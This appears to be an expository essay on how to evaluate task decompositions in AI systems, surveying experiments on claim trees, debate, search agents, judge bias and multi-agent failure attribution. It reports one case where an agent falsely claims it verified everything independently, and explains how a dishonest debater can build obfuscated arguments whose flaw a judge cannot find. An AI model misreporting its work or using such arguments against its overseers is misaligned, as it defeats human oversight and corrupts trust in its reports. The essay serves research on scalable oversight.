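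Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually allow judges to check longer arguments. Under the weakest-step rule, deeper trees require more reliable judgments. If judges pass each sound step 85% of the time, independently, a sound four-step tree passes about half the time (0.85⁴ = 0.52), roughly the recall in the third row, and a sound 20-step tree passes 4% of the time. Simpler steps might be easier to judge, but the experiment does not show that they are. Trees with subclaims did slightly better than shorter trees that went straight from quotes to the claim, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

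### Why false claims passed and true ones failed

Ought looked for the causes of the errors made using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It describes nine false claims that passed, although the precision and recall it reports for these settings imply eight. In eight of the nine trees, the judges overlooked a lack of evidence for some part of a claim. Eight of the nine trees also had steps that were too complex.

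One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic view of history, not its political statement. The subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading. Together they seemed to support the claim, but neither established that the reviewer was glad about the political statement, and the judges missed this gap. The opposing expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals and no quote could show that something was missing.

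In another tree, the false claim that a film featured high-school activists was supported by quotes calling them "rich kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review made clear that they were older and that one was a college graduate, but these clues were scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Ought estimates that such a short quote can make a false claim look more than 60% likely even though the full review would bring it below 10%. The judges' mistake was reasonable given what they saw, so better judges might have made it too.

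Under the same settings, the judges rejected 12 true claims. In eight cases, mistakes by the experts who wrote the trees contributed substantially, such as unclear evidence or an overly specific subclaim. In six cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer can praise a film throughout a paragraph without any one sentence proving, when quoted alone, that they liked it.

Ought counts all 12 as errors because it scores the judges against the truth of the claim. A judge who correctly rejects a badly built argument for a true claim therefore loses credit under this outcome score. If the eight rejections that involved writers' mistakes were fair, the judges' score rises from 29 correct verdicts out of 49 to 37. That estimate is generous, since some of the accepted trees for true claims may also have been faulty.

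The experiment was exploratory, and its results may not apply to other claims. Ought's employees wrote the claims and the trees, and chose claims that suited short arguments. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment, and many participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought asked them whether they had seen anything that gave them extra context and excluded their judgments if they had.

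### When no step looks wrong

A careful reader who knew the review could find the bad step in the claim trees, but in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe arguments in which even an expert cannot. They ran experiments on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two debaters defend different answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The debaters argued about physics questions, and the judges had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could not simply work out the answers.

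A dishonest debater could often make an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could only reply that there must be an error somewhere.

A version in formal logic shows how this works. To defend a false statement *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Together these prove *F*, so one of them must be false. The false one is the conditional if *A* is true, and *A* otherwise. The debater can then split each assertion in two the same way, using new statements that are also about 50% likely. There are now four assertions, and still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

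This argument would score well as a decomposition, because each split is logically valid and the assertions together are sufficient for the conclusion. Only one sub-answer is wrong, and nobody knows which, including the person who wrote the argument.

Judges cannot protect themselves by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. One honest physics argument already had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. If each of 30 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance of at least one error, so a dishonest debater can cast doubt on a sound argument by pointing to its length. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check for any flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few.

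One reply in the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post extends the problem of obfuscated arguments to iterated amplification, a training method in which a model learns to imitate a group of its own copies that divide up a question. There, an obfuscated argument corresponds to a decomposition with subquestions that the model does not know how to answer. Telling such a decomposition from a good one can require breaking down every subquestion in it.

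As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct these arguments for every physics question they studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also illustrate the problem with an argument about the factors of a very large number, which they say would probably not fool anyone in practice because the dishonest argument looks so different from the honest one.

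### Helping people find errors

People do better when they know what the answer should be. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought used this to improve systems that answer questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple decomposition, runs it on papers for which the right answers are known, and checks the intermediate results to find the step that failed. For example, if the system misidentifies the placebo used in a medical trial, it may have picked the wrong section of the paper or misread the right one. The developer then improves that step, perhaps by having the system list the experiments in the paper before asking about each one's placebo, and tries again.

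Accuracy on held-out papers rose from 25% to 65% for placebos, from 53% to 70% for whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing research. The models dated from 2022 or earlier. The developers also reworded prompts and changed other settings, so better decompositions explain only part of these gains. A developer who always has the right answer also knows there is an error to look for, whereas the judges of the film claims had to work out whether there was one.

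Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, score decompositions by how much they help people. GPT-4 wrote programs for difficult programming problems and then split them into smaller functions, each with its own subtask. Programmers tried to repair the faulty ones. The score of a decomposition, its "assistive value", is

*η* = ∫₀ᵀ *q*(*t*) d*t*,

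where *q*(*t*) is the share of tests that the program passes after *t* minutes of repair and *T* is the time limit. It rewards both speed and success. Suppose a program starts out passing 40% of its tests and the limit is 60 minutes. If one decomposition allows a programmer to fix everything at minute 40, its value is 40 × 0.4 + 20 × 1 = 36. If another allows the same repair at minute 10, its value is 54, although both programs end up correct.

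Wen and colleagues recorded how people repaired different decompositions of the same program and asked them what had helped. They gave GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse decompositions as examples, then had it criticise, revise and rank new ones. The study involved 30 programmers and 177 hours of work. On 30 problems that GPT-4 had failed, non-experts fully repaired 30% of the original programs and 63.3% of the decomposed ones. Experts, including olympiad medallists, repaired 56.7% and 90%. Non-experts with decompositions therefore did about as well as experts without them. Decomposition also reduced the time non-experts needed to reach an average of 68% of tests passed from 40 minutes to 12. It helped mainly on hard problems and very little on easy ones.

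The study also tested whether people can tell in advance which decomposition will help. Participants saw two decompositions and chose one without repairing either program. Their choice matched the measured assistive value 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with them. Choosing by a standard measure of code complexity was right 48.4% of the time.

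This result is a reason for caution about treating human preferences as the correct scores for decompositions. It doesn't show that people can't recognise a wrong decomposition, because Wen and colleagues rejected any split version that behaved differently from the original program on the test cases. The alternatives therefore differed mainly in how they presented the same code. People may be better at noticing an irrelevant or missing subquestion than at predicting how quickly a programmer will find a bug.

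In a study by Zhang and colleagues, splitting database queries into pieces also helped people find errors in them. Both this study and Wen and colleagues' study of programs used software to keep the pieces faithful to the original, so participants did not have to judge whether the pieces add up to the whole, which Ought's judges found very hard. Programs and queries are also more precise than film reviews, which could explain part of the difference. Wen and colleagues did not test programs chosen for subtle errors that people tend to overlook, which would be most similar to an obfuscated argument.

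### Do the failures count against factoring in general?

Some critics of factored cognition consider Relay's poor result predictable, arguing that anyone who has worked at a company has seen how badly groups divide up thinking. One of their examples is a contract between businesses, where the owner knows what the deal should achieve and a lawyer knows the law. If people could factor such problems well, the two together would write as good a contract as an owner who was also a legal expert. The critics doubt that this usually happens, even though people have had a financial incentive for centuries to make it work. They accept that some work splits well, such as production lines, and they are more hopeful about mathematics. But a plan to make AI safe by splitting every hard question would fail if there were even one essential question that nobody could split.

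A second-hand account from a Relay player supports this view. The player reportedly said that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually someone would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. If so, even the solved problems are poor evidence for factoring. But the records are more mixed. On one solved problem, players built quickly on each other's work and reached the right answer within three attempts.

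One objection is that large companies achieve things no individual could. The critics reply that a hundred people have a hundred times as many working hours. They add that factored cognition also requires that no worker do a large part of the thinking, and in most companies somebody does.

Other replies point to differences between people and AI systems. Copies of one model could share a goal, so they would not compete for credit or promotion as employees do. Developers could also design a careful way of working together once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each new employee. The critics find the point about training persuasive but are less convinced by the one about a shared goal, because most people in bureaucracies already mean well. They add that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, which is a bad sign for a method that relies on very large trees of workers.

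How much Relay adds to this argument depends on what people expected from it. Before the games began, one defender of factored cognition predicted that ten-minute turns would be far too short for one of the harder problems, and that splitting it up would take more than 50 times as long as working alone. They would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. On this view, Relay showed that ten minutes is too short to understand a stranger's half-finished work, which leaves open what people or models could do with longer turns and some practice.

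Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents has since reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which shows that a very large group of AI workers can divide up a hard intellectual task. But the task was in mathematics, where the critics expected factoring to work best, and the agents had a proof checker, which the owner and the lawyer do not have.

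## When does a correct answer hide a bad decomposition?

Scoring only final answers can miss a bad decomposition, because a system can still reach the right answer. In two 2026 studies of search agents, between 22% and 40% of right answers came from runs with at least one flawed step, although not all of those flaws were in the subquestions.

### How a bad plan can end in a right answer

In the earlier example of Utzon and Gehry, the correct answer is that Gehry was older when his building opened, and a system can reach that answer from several bad plans.

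In the simplest case, the model can produce the answer from its training data. If the planner's subquestions cover only the two buildings' heights, a composer that learned the comparison in training can still answer "Gehry" without using either height. A model may also skip the subquestions. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had a search engine and whose training mainly rewarded correct final answers. The model answered 31% of 350 test questions without searching. The paper doesn't report how many of those answers were correct.

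An executor can also silently answer a better question than the one it received. Suppose the planner asks when work on each building began, but the original question depends on when they opened. If the executor has access to the original question, it may return the opening dates instead. A developer who reads only the sub-answers will see 1973 and 1997 and have no reason to suspect the planner.

If the planner doesn't request the opening dates, the composer may supply them from memory and do the subtractions anyway. Similarly, after a faulty split, Llama 3 70B's merging step solved a whole problem directly.

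Two errors can also cancel out. If a composer has only the dates of birth and remembers nothing else, it will pick Utzon, who was born earlier. But if an executor misreports Gehry's year of birth as 1909, the composer will pick Gehry, which is the correct answer. Correcting only the executor's mistake would then make the final answer wrong.

Luck matters more when there are few possible answers. In the invented example from the first section, 20 of 100 plans are unsound, and 56 of the 80 sound ones succeed. If every unsound plan leads to a random guess between two options, 10 of them succeed, so 15% of right answers come from unsound plans (10 of 66). With 20 options, only one succeeds, and the share is below 2% (1 of 57). A benchmark of yes-or-no questions can therefore hide much more bad planning than one with open answers.

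### Early evidence from two-step questions

Researchers noticed this problem before language models commonly wrote their own plans. HotpotQA, a benchmark from 2018, contains questions meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In one setting, a model receives those two paragraphs and eight distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues built a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine facts from two of them. It still scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. The best system in their comparison scored 70.

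One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. A sound decomposition would be to identify the animal (the bonobo) and then look up its former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can find "pygmy chimpanzee" there without identifying what the reserve protects.

Min and colleagues read 100 questions meant to require using one fact to find the next, and judged that only 27 did. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example, and in 26, part of the question was unnecessary. People could take the same shortcuts. Graduate students scored 87 when they saw all ten paragraphs and 82 when one of the two important paragraphs was missing.

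This shows that the intended steps were often unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether a model could do them. To test that, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...*, split 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two subquestions each, with software drafting the splits and people correcting them. Three leading models then answered the whole questions and the subquestions separately. When a model got a whole question right, it got at least one of the subquestions wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of cases, depending on the model.

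For example, one model correctly answered 1999 when asked what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. When asked which film that was, it chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. Tang and colleagues suggest that it found the year by looking near the band's name, which doesn't require knowing the film.

Those rates count an answer as wrong if its wording differs at all from the reference. Under the looser matching rule that Tang and colleagues also used, the rates calculated from their counts are 38% to 49%. Some of the remaining failures must have another cause, because the second subquestion always had the same answer as the whole question, yet even under the looser rule the models got it wrong in 14% to 26% of the cases where they had answered the whole question correctly. A model that gives the right year for a long question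 and the wrong year for a shorter version is probably sensitive to wording. The models didn't write these subquestions, so the study shows that right answers can hide missing steps, but not how often planners write bad subquestions.

Later benchmarks were designed to prevent these shortcuts. *MuSiQue* (2021) builds its questions from single-step questions, joining two only if the answer to one is a named person, place or thing that the other mentions. It then selects combinations that require connected reasoning. Because each question is built from simpler ones, it comes with a reference decomposition.

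### How often flawed steps lead to right answers

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) studies agents that write their own search queries, which are a kind of subquestion. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, alternates between reasoning and searching until it answers. To produce training examples, the software tries several possible next steps at each point and continues from each one. It then pairs a preferred step with a rejected one, and training makes the preferred step more likely. In one version, the choice between steps depends only on the final answers they led to. In the other, a second model also marks each step itself as good or bad.

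Kim and colleagues compared the two versions with three other search agents on 1,500 questions. A language model, QwQ-32B, graded every step before the final answer, and its input did not identify which system had produced each step. The last column in the table is calculated from the other two.

| System | Right answers | Share with a flawed step | Right answers with no flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
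| Pairs chosen by outcome alone | 447 | 40.3% | 267 |
| Pairs chosen with step marks (PRO-Step) | 474 | 26.8% | 347 |
| Search-R1 | 439 | 33.3% | 293 |
| StepSearch | 457 | 33.0% | 306 |
| ReasonRAG | 430 | 21.6% | 337 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both versions drew on the same set of sampled steps. Adding the step marks produced 27 more right answers but 80 more with no flawed step, so accuracy alone would not show most of the improvement.

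Selecting training examples by outcome alone also put flawed successes on the preferred side more often, in 19.8% of cases compared with 10.7% when the step marks counted too. Some flawed successes remained because the marks carry limited weight. A good mark adds 0.3 to a step's score, so a flawed step that scores 0.8 for its results still beats a sound step that scores 0.4 for its results.

The marking rules cover both choosing a subquestion and answering it. A search query is flawed if it is vague, repeats a failed attempt or brings back irrelevant documents. These are mostly problems with the choice of subquestion, though the search engine can also cause irrelevant results. Other rules cover errors in the answer, such as confusing two people or making a claim the documents don't support. Kim and colleagues don't break down the 40.3% and 26.8% by type of flaw. In the data they used to train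 the step marker, about 98% of the flawed steps before the final answer were searches, but a search step can also include the reasoning that led to the query.

The absolute rates are less certain than the difference between them. QwQ-32B was told to mark a step as bad unless it made a verifiable contribution, so even restating the question counts as a flaw. When Claude Opus 4.7 marked a sample of steps by the same rules, the two models agreed on 77% of searches (kappa 0.52), 56% of reasoning steps (kappa 0.12) and 91% of final answers, which don't count here. Small marking errors also add up, because a single flagged step makes the whole run count as flawed. If the marker wrongly flags one sound step in ten, it will find a flaw in 19% of sound two-step runs and 27% of sound three-step runs.

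In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had experts apply a stricter definition of an error to 2,790 runs by research agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of a run counted as an error only if it introduced a mistaken or unsupported judgment into the path to the answer. Failed searches and mistakes that the agent later recovered from did not count by themselves. Even so, 36.9% of successful runs contained an error, compared with 97.3% of failed ones. These rates imply that about 27% of the 1,890 runs with an error ended in a correct answer.

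Few of these errors came from searching. The experts found an error in 2.9% of the segments where an agent was searching, but in 60.5% of those where it was choosing between candidates or committing to an answer. In PRO-Step, by contrast, searches made up almost all the flawed steps. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, because Kim and colleagues' rules count an unproductive search as a flaw, while Wang and colleagues' experts consider it normal exploration. A decomposition score for search agents therefore needs a clear rule on whether a reasonable query that finds nothing counts against the planner.

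### Markers who see the result

Reading the whole run should reveal these flaws, but a right answer may make the reader less careful. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to find the title of a history essay whose author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent sensibly began with the talks and sent a worker to look for the historian. The worker named someone and claimed to have found all seven talks, but the record contains no searches by the worker. The main agent then gave the correct title and reported that it had verified everything independently.

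When language models checked this run for errors, they reported none in many of the settings with a simple prompt. Wang and colleagues think the correct final answer influenced them. This is plausible, but one case cannot establish it. The judges did not receive the reference answer, so they would have had to recognise the title as correct, and the agent's confident claim of verification could equally have persuaded them. With simple prompts, the judges also missed most errors in general, finding only 22% to 34% of the flawed segments even on the benchmark's easier runs. A better test would show judges the same run with a right and a wrong final answer.

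In the first of five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same facts in both versions.

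Across all matched cases, the average rating was 0.70 points higher after a success. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and both the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which would have reduced the effect.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even people who said the outcome should not count rated the decision higher after a success.

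Baron and Hershey do not argue that evaluators should always ignore results. If an evaluator doesn't know what the physician knew, a death is some evidence that the risk was higher than it seemed. For the same reason, someone who has not read a plan can learn something from whether it succeeded. But someone who can read the original question and the subquestions has what they need to judge validity and coverage, so the result should not change those scores. The result can still help show whether the plan suits a particular executor, although a single run is weak evidence.

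The simplest protection is to hide the final answer from the judge until it has marked the steps. PRO-Step's step labels lacked this protection because QwQ-32B was given the reference answer while marking. Another option is to have the judge list the agent's claims and check the evidence for each one. Wang and colleagues' own system does this, and it found 58% to 67% of the flawed segments in the easier runs.

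### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Developers can also try to make the final answer depend on the sub-answers. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model that shared its base with Claude 1.3. In their "factored decomposition", the model writes a list of subquestions and answers each one in a new context that doesn't include the original question. As answers arrive, it updates the list and fills them into later subquestions. When it has enough information, it receives the original question along with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses a final answer.

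They compared this with ordinary chain of thought and a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context. The 1,200 questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks, one of which was a set of yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA.

To test whether the final answer depended on the reasoning, researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite everything after it, and asked for the final answer again. In a third test, they told the model that the user believed a particular wrong answer. If the model's accuracy fell but its reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, the stated reasoning did not fully explain its answer.

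| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting off the reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The sensitivity score in the second row is roughly how often the shortened reasoning led to a different answer. Using separate contexts did best on all three tests but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. Writing subquestions in one context barely lowered accuracy and made the model more responsive to mistakes, but also more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

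Part of the lost accuracy may come from bad subquestions that a shared context would have hidden. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, and occasionally asked them again without success. In a shared context, the model could have used the original question to work out what they meant. The researchers did not measure how many wrong answers these subquestions caused.

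A correct answer can also hide a bad plan when the steps run in separate contexts. The executors can no longer see the original question, but the composer can, so it could ignore every sub-answer and answer the question directly. It could often be right, since the model answered 72.8% of the questions correctly with no examples and no written reasoning. Even with separate contexts, about two thirds of answers stayed the same after an inserted mistake. Some of those mistakes probably didn't matter to the answer, and the model could sometimes have corrected them in later steps, so this doesn't mean it ignored its sub-answers two thirds of the time.

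A more basic limit is that a final answer can depend completely on a bad decomposition. The plan that asks when construction began leads the composer to answer Gehry. If an executor reported 1963 instead of 1993 for Bilbao, the composer would calculate Gehry's age as 34 and answer Utzon. Because the answer changes, the plan would pass the inserted-mistake test even though it asks for the wrong dates.

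### When a rescued plan is harmless

Some of these flaws may not matter. A user who only wants to know which architect was older loses nothing if the composer correctly fills in a forgotten date. Developers also want systems that can recover from mistakes. Kim and colleagues kept marking steps after an error because an agent can recover by rewriting its search. A flaw may also affect only part of the work. Chen and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that picks body wash instead of lotion, which undermines its choice of size and scent but not its check of the price. An irrelevant subquestion that no later step uses only wastes time and money.

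The rescue becomes a problem when it depends on conditions that later change. In the invented example, if a new composer could not rescue the 8 unsound plans that succeed, accuracy would fall from 64% to 56% with the same planner. HotpotQA provides a real example of a shortcut that stopped working. When Min and colleagues chose distractors more likely to mislead their single-paragraph model, its F1 score fell from 67 to 47. Retraining on similar distractors raised it to 60, although the model still could not combine two paragraphs. When the model had to use paragraphs retrieved from all of Wikipedia, it scored 38, mostly because the search often missed the right paragraphs.

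Rescued plans can also do harm in training, because the model learns to repeat them. When Kim and colleagues trained their model on outcomes alone, it gave exactly the right answer to 32.7% of questions on average across five benchmarks, compared with 34.5% when they also used step scores. The difference is modest, and rescued plans may not explain all of it. Some other training methods give no reward for delegation that contributed nothing.

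People may also rely on more than the final answer. A reader who wanted the title of the history essay got it, but one who repeated the claim about the seven talks would be passing on something nobody had checked. A developer who saw the construction plan succeed might reuse it for other buildings. If one architect is 50 when construction begins and 55 at the opening, and the other is 45 and 60, the plan would pick the wrong architect even if every executor answered correctly.

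## When is a good decomposition blamed for a failure elsewhere?

When a run ends in a wrong answer, it is easy to blame the planner, because every later step started from its subquestions. In the invented example from the first section, the planner was not at fault in two thirds of the failures. A study of database queries suggests something similar for a real system, though its evidence is weaker than it looks. Tracing a single failure to one agent and one step is even harder, partly because researchers disagree about what makes a step responsible.

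### Valid subquestions, wrong queries

Liao and colleagues tested whether decomposition helps a model write database queries. Experts wrote 100 questions about a US government database of bridges, along with a correct query for each. Under direct generation, a model wrote the whole query at once. In the other two conditions, a manager could split the question into subquestions, solvers wrote a query for each one, and a composer merged them into a single query. The manager was told to split either only questions that needed two or more stages of computation (selective decomposition) or everything except trivial lookups (forced decomposition). The table shows the percentage of final queries that returned the correct result.

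| Model | Direct | Selective decomposition | Forced decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 85 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 80 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86 | 85 | 85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 79 | 73 |

No model did better with decomposition, and Liao and colleagues found no statistically significant gain in any condition. With GPT-4.1-mini, forced decomposition correctly answered five questions that direct generation got wrong, but missed six that direct generation got right. It also took more than three times as long. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did better without decomposition on two other databases, with about 30 questions each.

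The manager's subquestions were mostly valid, though those scores might lead a developer to rewrite its instructions. Two annotators labelled 258 subquestions from 82 decompositions as valid or invalid, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 250 valid (96.9%), and 76 of the 82 decompositions had no invalid subquestions. If this run failed about as often as the forced GPT-4.1-mini run in the table, it produced about 15 wrong answers. Even if all six decompositions with an invalid subquestion led to wrong answers, at least nine failures would need another explanation.

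Liao and colleagues traced some of the failures to the composer. One question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's rank by average bridge age and by total deck area. The ranks should have compared all the states, but the final query picked the 15 states first and then ranked them against one another. A state with the 20th-oldest bridges in the country could therefore be ranked third. Other queries failed only because the composer had added a harmless column. Such differences in presentation can make decomposition look worse than it is. With GPT-4.1, forced decomposition scored 7 points below direct generation under the strict comparison, but only 2 points below when the comparison ignored column names and tolerated larger numerical differences.

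Query writing and composition therefore seem mostly to blame, as Liao and colleagues conclude. But the decompositions could still be partly at fault. The annotators judged only whether the subquestions were valid, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that valid subquestions can be incomplete or out of order.

In the question about the 15 states, "Rank the states by average bridge age" is a valid subquestion. But if the plan did not specify that the ranking should include every state and come before the selection, the composer's mistake came from a gap in the plan, because order and dependencies are part of the decomposition.

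The annotated decompositions also came from GPT-4.1-mini, so they are weak evidence about GPT-4o, which scored 4 to 5 points lower with decomposition. They apparently came from a different run than the forced GPT-4.1-mini run in the table, which split 72 questions, not 82. Liao and colleagues don't report which of the 82 decompositions ended in a wrong answer.

The labels are less certain than the two annotators' 96.1% agreement suggests. Nearly all the labels were "valid", so chance would produce 94% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.36. The annotators disagreed on ten subquestions, and only eight were finally labeled invalid, so although most subquestions were clearly valid, it is much less clear which ones were invalid.

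### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for each failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches, files and other tools. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. The other 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

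Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o use three procedures to look for the agent and step that caused the failure. In "all-at-once", it read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In "step-by-step", it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it labeled a mistake. In "binary search", it chose the half of the log it labeled as containing the mistake, then repeated this on that half until one step was left.

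All-at-once judging was best at naming the agent responsible for the failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Step-by-step judging was best at naming the step, but averaged only 14.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole log to compare the agents, but has trouble finding one step in so much text. The averages cover both kinds of system, and include tests where the judge was given the correct answer to the original question and tests where it wasn't.

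Two methods from 2026 do much better. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, which turns the log into a graph of subtasks, agents and steps. It writes a checklist of what each subtask should have achieved, then works backwards from the subtasks that fell short. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, which starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information behind it. It selects up to four suspicious steps, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

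The table compares the percentages of correct attributions when the judge did not know the correct answer to the original question.

| | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All-at-once, GPT-4o | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| Step-by-step, GPT-4o | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
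| Binary search, GPT-4o | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the generated teams, all three 2025 procedures found the responsible step less often than random choice would. EMFA uses the same GPT-4o model, so its improvement comes from the method rather than a newer model. CHIEF, when given the correct answer, identified the responsible step in 52.0% of runs from the generated teams. FAMAS, a 2025 method that repeats the failed task many times and compares the runs, reached 41.4% on the hand-built system. Even the best methods therefore miss the responsible step in nearly half of the runs from generated teams and more than half of those from the hand-built system.

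Some of the improvement may come from learning which agents the annotators tend to blame. EMFA includes rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. Rules that match the annotators' habits would raise accuracy without making the method better at explaining failures.

Training on labelled runs can also help. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a trained model that named the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%, compared with 59.8% and 20.5% for all-at-once judging. These figures come from a different benchmark, TracerTraj, so they cannot be ranked with the Who&When results.

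The logs may also lack the evidence needed to tell a planner's error from an executor's. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not all the instructions and context it received, so a reader may be unable to tell whether an executor ignored a detail or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed for this reason. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs. Access to the inputs and a description of the system raised the accuracy of all-at-once judging from 51% to 62% for identifying the responsible agent and from 16% to 28% for identifying the step.

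### Two rules, two culprits

Even with a complete log, which step gets blamed depends on what "responsible" means. Who&When defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. TraceElephant defines it as the first step after which failure is inevitable. These can be called the *earliest-correction rule* and the *point-of-no-return rule*.

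The second section's subquestion, "When did the Guggenheim Museum open?", is ambiguous because it leaves out Bilbao. This time the executor's instructions include the original question, so a careful executor could work out which museum the planner means. This executor still returns 1959, the year the New York museum opened, and the composer, which only does the calculation, wrongly answers Utzon.

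Under the earliest-correction rule, the planner is responsible. If it had added "in Bilbao", the executor would have returned 1997, and the composer would have answered correctly. Correcting the executor's reply would also have led to a correct answer, but the planner's mistake came first.

Under the point-of-no-return rule, the executor is responsible. The run could still have succeeded after the planner's mistake, because the executor had the information to resolve the ambiguity. Failure became unavoidable once 1959 reached a composer that only subtracts.

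Small changes to the system can move the blame again, even if the planner writes exactly the same subquestion.

| System | Earliest-correction rule | Point-of-no-return rule |
|---|---|---|
| Executor sees the original question, composer only calculates | Planner | Executor |
| Executor sees only the subquestion, composer only calculates | Planner | Planner |
| Executor sees the original question, composer must also check the dates | Planner | Composer |

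In the second row, the executor could still pick Bilbao by luck, so failure is not yet inevitable when the planner finishes. Chen and colleagues deal with such cases by considering each agent's role. In their example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier misses the error. They hold the verifier responsible because its job was to catch such errors. An executor that receives only an ambiguous subquestion has no comparable duty to guess what the planner meant.

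The subquestion would get a lower decomposition score in all three rows because it is not self-contained. Failure attribution therefore can't replace a decomposition score. Developers can use it to find where a particular system might have avoided a failure, but the planner may escape blame only because another agent was supposed to catch its mistakes.

Both rules have problems when taken literally. In the formal version of the earliest-correction rule, Zhang and colleagues replace the mistaken step with a correct one, then adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". But if all the later steps are also made correct, the earliest mistake will always count as responsible, however harmless it was. EMFA's version avoids this by letting the run continue from the corrected step without further intervention. The point-of-no-return rule can place responsibility too late. Without assumptions about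 roles, failure would rarely be inevitable before the final answer, because a capable composer could nearly always discard the sub-answers and start again.

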